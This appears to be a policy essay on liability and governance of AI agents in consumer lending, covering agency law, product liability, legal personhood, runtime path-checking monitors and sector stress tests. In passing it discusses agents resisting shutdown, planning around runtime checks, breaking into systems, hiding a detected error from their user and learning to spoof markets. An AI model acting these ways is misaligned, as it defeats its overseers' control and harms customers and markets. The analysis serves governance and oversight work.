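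| What the loan agent does | Likely claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer the wrong cost of early repayment | The customer sues the lender for a false statement | She must show that she reasonably relied on it |
| Sets a low limit because payslips were late | The applicant sues the lender under data protection law | She must show a breach of that law and a resulting loss |
| Deletes a customer's personal files | In the EU, the customer sues the software firm under the directive | She must show what the loss was worth |
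| Lends to someone who can't repay | The lender sues the software firm under their contract | The contract may cap the compensation |

The lender can't use the directive to recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim under it. If 200 bad loans cost the lender £600,000 and its contract with the software firm caps compensation at a year's fees of £80,000, the lender bears at least £520,000. It therefore has good reason to watch the agent, but the software firm has much less reason to fix it.

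### English law and an American proposal

The UK has not copied the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the EU's older one, and it is doubtful whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms, as Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports. The draft had defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that "autonomous" here means unpredictable, opaque and hard for the user to control.

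The taskforce concluded that English law can mostly deal with AI harms without a special regime. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation among the existing tools. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), a business can't avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, which fits *Moffatt*. Professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, or for not using it when a competent colleague would have. But developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain.

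The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the draft didn't bind courts and gave no view on reform. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final version also considers non-delegable duties. Someone with such a duty, like a hospital treating a patient, can delegate the work but stays responsible for the care taken in it. This could stop some organisations from blaming a supplier.

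The taskforce is probably right that judges can apply old principles to AI, as they did to cars and computers, but victims may still lose. For example, a settled rule against negligence claims for financial loss gives lenders certainty but prevents the loan applicant from recovering that loss in negligence.

In the US, the draft SAFE AI Act would place more of the risk on developers. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a model broke into a company's system during a test, the company could then have a claim without showing that the developer foresaw the break-in. In the case of the loan agent, the developer's liability would depend largely on whether a court attributed the low limits to the model or to the product the software firm built on it.

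### Authority and loyalty

The law of agency governs many relationships in which people delegate work to others they can't fully control. A principal, such as a client, authorises an agent, such as a broker, to act on her behalf and under her control. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse AI agents. He doesn't claim that agency law applies directly to AI agents, since a legal agent has to be a person or an organisation.

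An agent may act only within its authority, but instructions are never complete. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't specified what it may sell or how it may advertise. A human agent has to interpret such instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often. But too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating.

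The duty of loyalty governs conduct that the principal's instructions don't address. A human agent must not profit secretly from the principal's business, help the other side of a deal or misuse confidential information. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more immediate problem is that the companies that build these agents have commercial interests. A customer's personal agent might recommend a lender because that lender pays the agent's supplier. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such hidden influences, and that lawyers should adapt it rather than abandon it.

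An AI agent that is completely loyal to its user could still harm other people. A lender's agent, for example, might learn which borrowers rarely complain and charge them more. Kolt therefore wants AI agents to take account of people other than their users, but concedes that nobody has settled whose interests should count or how to weigh them.

Agency law also restricts delegation. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. A similar rule would stop the loan agent from recruiting another AI system to check an employer's details unless the lender had allowed it. Kolt doubts that such rules can deal with large networks of agents, where subagents may work together in ways no principal wanted.

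### Which remedies carry over to AI

Principals use incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control human agents. Kolt examines how well each works on AI.

Incentives carry over least well to AI agents. A lender can pay its officers a bonus for loans that customers repay, but an AI loan agent has no use for a bonus. Developers could build an agent to care about its own money, but it would then have a reason to put its interests ahead of the lender's, which is the conflict that agency law exists to control. Incentives also address motivation, while AI agents often fail through lack of competence, for example by misreading a scanned payslip.

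The monitoring used for human agents partly works for AI agents. An AI agent can record everything it does, and the lender can rerun its decisions with one fact changed, which is impossible with an officer. But people struggle to keep up with an AI agent, and Kolt, citing Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, adds that it is hard for people to supervise systems meant to outperform them. Other AI systems could supervise the agent, but they might have the same weaknesses. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to act on it.

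Ending the relationship carries over to AI agents better than other forms of enforcement. The lender can switch off the agent without notice or severance pay, although this may be expensive if the lender's business depends on the agent, and a capable agent might resist. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter software. An agent that valued its own freedom might respond to threats, but it would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

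Kolt's analysis of the agent itself is convincing, but the firms behind the agent still care about money and reputation, so incentives and penalties can work on them. The main question in liability for AI agents is therefore which firm to hold responsible.

### When autonomy reduces liability

Applying agency law mechanically could assign liability badly, because a principal's liability for the wrongs of an agent who isn't an employee depends largely on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators of AI could then avoid liability by failing to control it. For example, a lender that checked every payment would take on more legal risk than one that left its agent unsupervised.

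American agency law also makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. That rule would fit the lender's decisions well, but it covers only foreseeable harm. Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Employers have a stricter duty. They are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. This rule, called vicarious liability, is difficult to apply to the loan agent because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software without legal personality can't commit one. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, avoid this difficulty with the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. A court could apply it by asking whether the lender would have been liable if a loan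 officer had done the same thing.

Kolt would allocate liability according to each firm's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. This is more sensible than looking for the guiltiest firm, but the two criteria can conflict. If the model company is the richest firm but the lender could most easily have prevented the harm, holding the model company liable would compensate victims but weaken the lender's reason to take care.

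Agency law holds specialists to a higher standard of care, so a purpose-built loan agent should arguably meet a higher standard than a general assistant. Kolt warns that large developers might respond by refusing to build specialised agents, leaving that work to smaller firms with less money for safety.

### Contracts that an agent makes

If the loan agent misreads a monthly income of £1,800 as £18,000 and agrees a £5,000 loan, the contract usually binds the lender. The lender chose to contract through software, and the customer had no reason to suspect an error.

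The UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that leads to the same result. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, the user of an automated contracting system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but existing English law similarly prevents a party from holding someone to an offer it knew was a mistake. If the customer asks to borrow £5,000 and the agent offers £50,000 at no interest, she should realise something has gone wrong.

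Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program belonging to B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that Quoine had no right to do so. The court looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known or believed, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake.

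That reasoning worked for programs that always gave the same output for the same input, because the programmer had in effect decided in advance how they would trade. Nobody at the software firm chose the terms of any loan, so the reasoning fits the loan agent poorly. If courts looked only at what programmers knew, almost every contract would stand, however absurd. UNCITRAL's question, whether the other party ought to have noticed, is better for agents, but it is harder to apply when the other party is also using an agent. A customer's personal agent might detect that the £50,000 offer is an error and accept it without telling her. A court would then have to decide whether she counts as knowing what her agent detected.

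The same rule can work against customers. If a customer's personal agent borrows more than she allowed, the contract may bind her unless the lender ought to have realised that the agent was exceeding its authority. British and EU consumers can usually withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, but they have to repay the money with interest for the days they had it.

A lender bound by a bad loan may not be able to collect all of it. Under the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974, a court can reduce a debt if the relationship between lender and borrower was unfair, and the lender's failure to check that the borrower could afford the loan may help to show this. The lender may also face regulatory penalties.

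### Legal personhood for AI

Some scholars would make the agent itself a legal person that can own assets and be sued. Companies have this status without being conscious, and New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017. That same year, the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the EU has since dropped the idea.

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes that an AI system operate through a company with a narrow purpose, owned by a holding company that is under human control and bears ultimate liability. He argues that holding developers or users responsible becomes a formality once they no longer make the decisions. He reports that a pilot with limited companies in the EU is under development. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whose work he discusses, point out that an agent would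 need assets a court could seize in order to answer claims.

The usual objection to personhood is that it would let firms avoid responsibility. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of a £2 million loss, strict liability costs a solvent lender £20,000 a year on average. If the loan agent were a separate legal person with £10,000 in its account, and only the agent were liable, the expected cost would fall to £100. Victims would bear nearly all of the loss, and the lender would have almost no financial reason to make the agent safer. Baeyaert compares this with the way some owners have used companies to shield themselves from liability.

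Defenders of personhood reply that it need not replace human liability. Baeyaert proposes limited recognition in particular fields, with people and firms still ultimately responsible. Brensing's holding company has a similar purpose, though it protects victims only if it has enough money. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register of AI agents that would offer limited liability as a reason to register, though courts could still hold the people behind an agent liable when necessary.

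These safeguards answer the objection, but they also leave little reason to grant AI agents personhood. If the lender remains fully liable for the loan agent, an applicant gains nothing from being able to sue the agent too. The case for personhood is stronger for an "orphan" agent, one that keeps running after its owner has disappeared.

In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan distinguishes agents that one firm builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents whose developer and deployer nobody can identify. Agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail for the last group because there is nobody to hold responsible. Legal personhood alone doesn't help, since the agent would still have no representative or assets, and nobody would have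 a way to stop it.

Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries. Each agent would need registration, a verifiable identity, proof that someone can pay for harm, records for as long as it operates, and a way to suspend the agent. If an owner disappeared, the insurance would already be in place. But an owner who plans to disappear won't register, so the scheme also needs banks and cloud companies to refuse service to unregistered agents.

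## What remains uncovered when the approaches are combined

The lender has to comply with most of these approaches at once, and together they catch problems that each would miss alone. An applicant who asks for an explanation may learn that late payslips lowered her limit. The Consumer Duty then gives the lender a reason to check how many other customers were treated the same way. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the loan agent, the software firm will also have to reduce the risk in the product.

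When the agent sets limits and pays out, the main duties are:

| Source of duty | Lender | Software firm | Model company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Oversee and monitor the agent, keep logs, assess effects on rights (from December 2027) | Manage risks, test, document, assess conformity, monitor after sale (from December 2027) | Document the model and inform firms that build on it; reduce systemic risks if the model is in that class |
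| Data protection law | Use data fairly, explain automated decisions, offer human review | Protect the data and follow the lender's instructions | Have a lawful basis for any personal data it uses |
| UK financial regulation | Deliver and monitor good outcomes, make senior managers responsible | Mostly what the lender's contract requires | Mostly what contracts require; resilience duties if the Treasury designates it as a critical third party |
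| Credit and equality law | Check affordability, avoid discrimination | Mostly indirect | Mostly indirect |
| Liability | Compensate for breaches of data protection law and for some false statements | In the EU, compensate for a defective product | In the EU, compensate for a defective component |

This list is incomplete. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act alongside eight other sets of EU rules, and which of them apply depends on what the agent does. More duties don't necessarily close the remaining gaps, and they can widen one of them.

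### Knowledge in one firm, duties in another

The model company has to tell the software firm about known weaknesses, such as biases in its training data. But as Reed and colleagues point out, it doesn't have to predict how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and probably couldn't.

Suppose the model's documentation warns that accuracy falls on poor-quality images. The software firm tests the agent on clean scans and finds no problem. The lender then offers loans to market traders, who photograph their paperwork with their phones. Each firm has been fairly reasonable, but nobody has put the three facts together, so the agent misreads the traders' income.

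The lender also has to answer different legal questions about the same pattern. If it finds that people with late payslips get lower limits, it has to ask:

- under data protection law, whether it used the payslip dates fairly and lawfully
- under equality law, whether the lower limits put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage
- under the Consumer Duty, whether customers got good outcomes
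- under the AI Act, whether the agent presents a risk that requires the lender to suspend it

One good set of test files would help to answer all four questions, so "incompatible", as Reed and colleagues call the questions that such laws raise, is too strong here. The solutions can conflict, though. If the agent ignores payslip dates, people with slow employers get fairer limits, but if lateness helps predict default, some customers will borrow more than they can repay. To check for ethnic bias, the lender needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law tightly restricts, although the amended AI Act eases that conflict in the EU.

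### The incentive not to look

The lender's own monitoring can produce evidence against it, and one finding of bias may count under several laws at once. Once the lender has found the bias, it plainly knows about it, so a regulator no longer has to show that it should have known.

Suppose the lender suspects that its agent treats some customers unfairly. If it investigates, it will have to spend £300,000 on compensation and repairs. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that someone else discovers the problem, which would cost it £1 million in compensation and fines. Not investigating therefore costs £100,000 on average, so a lender that thinks only about money won't investigate. It would investigate if the chance of discovery rose above 30%, or if a heavier penalty for failing to monitor raised the cost of discovery from £1 million to more than £3 million.

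Regulators can also encourage honesty by treating self-reported violations more leniently. Reed and colleagues quote an enforcement policy in which the UK's data protection regulator promises to take self-reporting into account. American aviation offers stronger protection, since a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI would have to preserve customers' right to compensation, or protecting the lender would leave them to bear the losses. Several regulators would also need to make the same promise, because leniency from one doesn't bind the others.

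### Agents that act alike

Most of the duties in the table concern one firm's conduct. Mills expects risks to shift towards system-wide harm as firms and consumers delegate more. Suppose 20 lenders use agents built on the same model, unemployment rises slightly, and every agent halves its credit limits at the same time. This may be sensible caution for any one lender, but when all 20 do it, households borrow and spend less and more people lose their jobs, which could trigger further cuts.

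An average failure rate doesn't show how likely many agents are to fail at once. Suppose 20 lenders each use an agent that has a 5% chance of wrongly halting loans in a given month. On average, one lender halts its loans each month, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least ten lenders halt loans in the same month is about one in 90 million. If a shared fault makes all the agents fail together, that chance is 5%.

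Reed and colleagues argue that agents trained on overlapping data may settle on similar strategies without colluding, and that the resulting herding could be stronger and faster than before. They are wrong to claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within days, probably because forced sales by one or more funds moved the prices of assets that the others held. A single AI model could spread the same mechanism across far more firms.

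The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous systems could amplify market volatility and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). That month, the European Central Bank found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A lender's credit agent and an investment fund's trading agent could therefore have the same weakness. These are warnings about what could happen, and few British financial firms yet let agents act with little human involvement.

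### Harm without a single author

Agents from different firms can also cause harm through their interactions. Suppose a customer's personal agent applies to 15 lenders to compare offers. Each lender's agent checks her credit file, and each check leaves a record. The later agents find a dozen recent checks, treat them as a sign of financial trouble and offer worse terms. Her agent responds by trying 15 more lenders. By the evening she can't borrow at a reasonable rate, although her finances haven't changed.

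Each agent's response was defensible, so she would struggle to show that any one firm broke a duty. The EU's Product Liability Directive wouldn't help her either, because her loss is purely financial.

Similar problems can arise within one firm. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a financial institution that keeps its advisers and traders apart so that confidential information about deals doesn't reach the traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. After the trading agent replies, the advisory agent may have information from both sides of the barrier, although neither agent broke a rule on its own. The institution is still responsible in this case, but if the agents belonged to different firms, there might be no responsible party.

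*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) reviews experiments in simulated markets. In one, a trading agent told only to maximise profit learned to "spoof", meaning to move prices by placing orders it didn't intend to complete. Agents at different firms could in theory divide such a scheme, so that no firm would see the whole pattern in its own data. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn manipulation without instruction, but they don't establish that agents from different firms would do it together.

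### Runtime governance

Kaptein and colleagues want software outside the agent to check each action before the agent carries it out, taking into account the sequence of steps so far, which they call a path. The path matters when the loan agent reads an applicant's bank statements and then emails her employer, because only the combination does harm.

Existing controls handle such sequences badly. An instruction not to leak data makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ordinary permissions can block or allow all emails, but they usually don't depend on what the agent has read.

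In the proposed model, a policy is a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record covering the organisation's other agents. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always produce the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later. If the separate policies give probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one violation is:

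v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose the lender has two policies. The leak policy applies when the agent tries to send something outside the firm. It takes the most sensitive document the agent has read, on a scale of 0 to 10, and divides that score by 10. The length policy divides the number of completed steps by 100, because an unusually long path may mean that something has gone wrong. The agent now proposes to email an employer:

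| Path so far | Leak policy | Length policy | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps; it has read only the application form (sensitivity 1) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 20 steps; it has also read bank statements (sensitivity 6) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| The same path, plus an officer's approval of the email | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

If the lender pauses any action scoring above 0.5, the email goes out on the first path but waits for an officer on the second. The last row assumes the lender wrote the leak policy so that approval lowers its score to 0.1.

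The formula treats the policies as independent, so twenty policies that each give a 5% probability produce a combined probability of 64%. That would pause an action that no single policy would have stopped.

A risk budget limits the expected number of tasks that end in a violation, added up across all the lender's agents. The lender tries to complete as much useful work as possible within that limit. With a budget of 0.1, 50 tasks that each have a 0.002 probability of ending in a violation would use all of it. The calculation has to include useful work because the lender could otherwise meet any budget by blocking everything.

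The budget counts only the probability at a task's final step, so it can undercount earlier risks. If the agent sends a risky email at step 21 and finishes by filing an internal note, the leak policy scores the note zero, and the email may barely affect the budget.

Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments. All three work at Kyvvu, which is developing such a system, and they say its scores currently indicate how serious a concern is and have not been tested as probabilities. A score of 0.68 would be a real probability only if about 68 of every 100 similar actions were violations, and nobody has enough labelled records to check this.

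The method would help most when several agents inside one firm cause harm together. It doesn't cover other firms' agents, and it could miss behavioural drift, such as the late payslip pattern, because each step looks harmless. It also assumes that agents don't plan ways around the checks, which Kaptein and colleagues call fragile. That assumption looks more fragile now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face.

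The system's records contain the sensitive data it protects. If the system stops working, the lender must either halt its agents or let them run unchecked. Small lenders would probably buy the system from a supplier, which would add another shared point of failure. The system could help firms meet the AI Act's duties on risk management, logs and oversight, but the Act doesn't require checks on whole paths.

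### Identifiers and activity records

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues examined three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Chan and others developed the idea of identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which compares AI systems with aircraft. An aircraft's identifier picks out one plane and leads to information about others of the same type. An AI identifier could similarly pick out one running copy of an agent.

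The lender might record each agent's purpose, owner, risk class and tools, along with a digital fingerprint of its definition, as Kaptein and colleagues suggest. If someone changes the agent's instructions, or the agent changes them itself, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Identifiers are the most direct way to help with harm that involves several firms. In the credit check example, the credit agency could see that one customer's agent was comparing offers and count its 15 applications as one. Investigators could also combine the firms' logs to work out the order of events, although this wouldn't settle who should pay.

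The case for identifiers rests largely on their success in other fields, and using them could seriously reduce users' privacy. A personal agent's log might reveal where its user shops, what she owes and which illnesses she has. Chan and colleagues also consider the danger of concentrating power, since a few cloud or model companies could end up with records of everyone's dealings. Kaptein and colleagues suggest limiting access by letting auditors see the record of decisions while keeping the content of each step under stricter control. Small developers could also suffer if banks and shops refuse agents that lack a recognised identifier.

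The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems and registration for most of them, but it doesn't require an identifier for each running agent. Singapore's voluntary framework recommends one.

### Duties to pass on information

Reed and colleagues conclude that regulation will need to make firms share much more information along the supply chain. They also suggest a milder step: regulators could publish guidance on what firms should obtain from their suppliers. For the loan agent, this might include the kinds of documents used in testing, known failures, planned changes to the model and incidents at other lenders. Suppliers could still refuse, but would find that harder to justify in negotiations.

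Industry wants some of this too. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report from the British technology trade body techUK, calls for technology providers to be more transparent and for financial firms to keep investing in maps of their dependencies and plans for replacing suppliers.

This remedy is better supported than the others, because the FCA's outsourcing rules have already changed suppliers' contracts with financial firms. But a supplier can't report a weakness that nobody has found. Suppliers and their customers also have to inform each other. The software firm would have learned that clean scans were a poor test only if the lender had told it about the traders and their phones.

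A software firm that serves 30 lenders could receive 30 different questionnaires, so a standard form would help small suppliers. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign suppliers could also face contradictory demands from different countries.

The AI Act already requires part of this exchange, while British financial regulation still works mainly through the lender's contracts.

### Stress tests for a whole sector

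In a stress test, regulators describe a crisis and check how firms would cope. They could test for herding among loan agents by having 20 lenders run their agents on the same 1,000 applications, first under normal conditions and then with unemployment three percentage points higher. If every agent cuts limits for the same 400 people, regulators have found a shared weakness that no lender could have found alone. A second round could add the job losses that the fall in lending would cause.

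British regulators have moved partway towards this. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee wanted tests for market shocks that automated systems trigger. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was already running simulations, and its testing would focus on herding.

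By October, the Bank of England was considering AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026)). The Bank has confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test will include advanced AI (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026)). That test covers cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, so a bank could do well even if its trading agents would sell the same assets as everyone else's.

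Regulators have long stress-tested banks, but AI agents are harder to test because their answers vary between runs and a new model can outdate the results. Kurshan and colleagues propose continuous monitoring instead, in which regulators' own software would collect anonymised data from many firms and search for collusion or shared failures. Nobody has tested the full scheme, but one component has worked in simulation, where training a manipulative trading model against a spoofing detector eventually stopped the manipulation.

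Pooled data could attract thieves, even without customers' names. Testing also takes staff time that small lenders may not have, so regulators could test the software firm's product once for all the lenders that use it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to test their computer systems, but it doesn't specifically require them to check whether their agents act alike. In the UK, AI-specific market tests remain a parliamentary recommendation.

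### The case for enforcement first

Regulators may already have enough rules and too few people to use them. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes the committee's finding that the government had made no progress on designating a major AI or cloud provider as a critical third party, although the law allowed it to. The EU has similar problems. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and national authorities weren't ready for the high-risk duties. If legislators add duties without adding staff, the same officials will have more reports to read.

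This argument is convincing about the incentive not to look. If better-staffed regulators raised the chance of discovery in the earlier example from 10% to 35%, the lender would save money by investigating, without any change in the law. The Bank of England's plans also suggest that it can run stress tests with its existing powers. But money may not be enough if most of the experts already work for the large AI companies.

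More inspectors would help much less when every firm has complied. They could examine all 30 lenders in the credit check example and find no breach. Someone would first have to write a rule, perhaps that credit agencies must count all applications an agent makes for one customer in a day as a single search. But inspectors who can compare many firms' records are also the most likely to notice that such a rule is missing.
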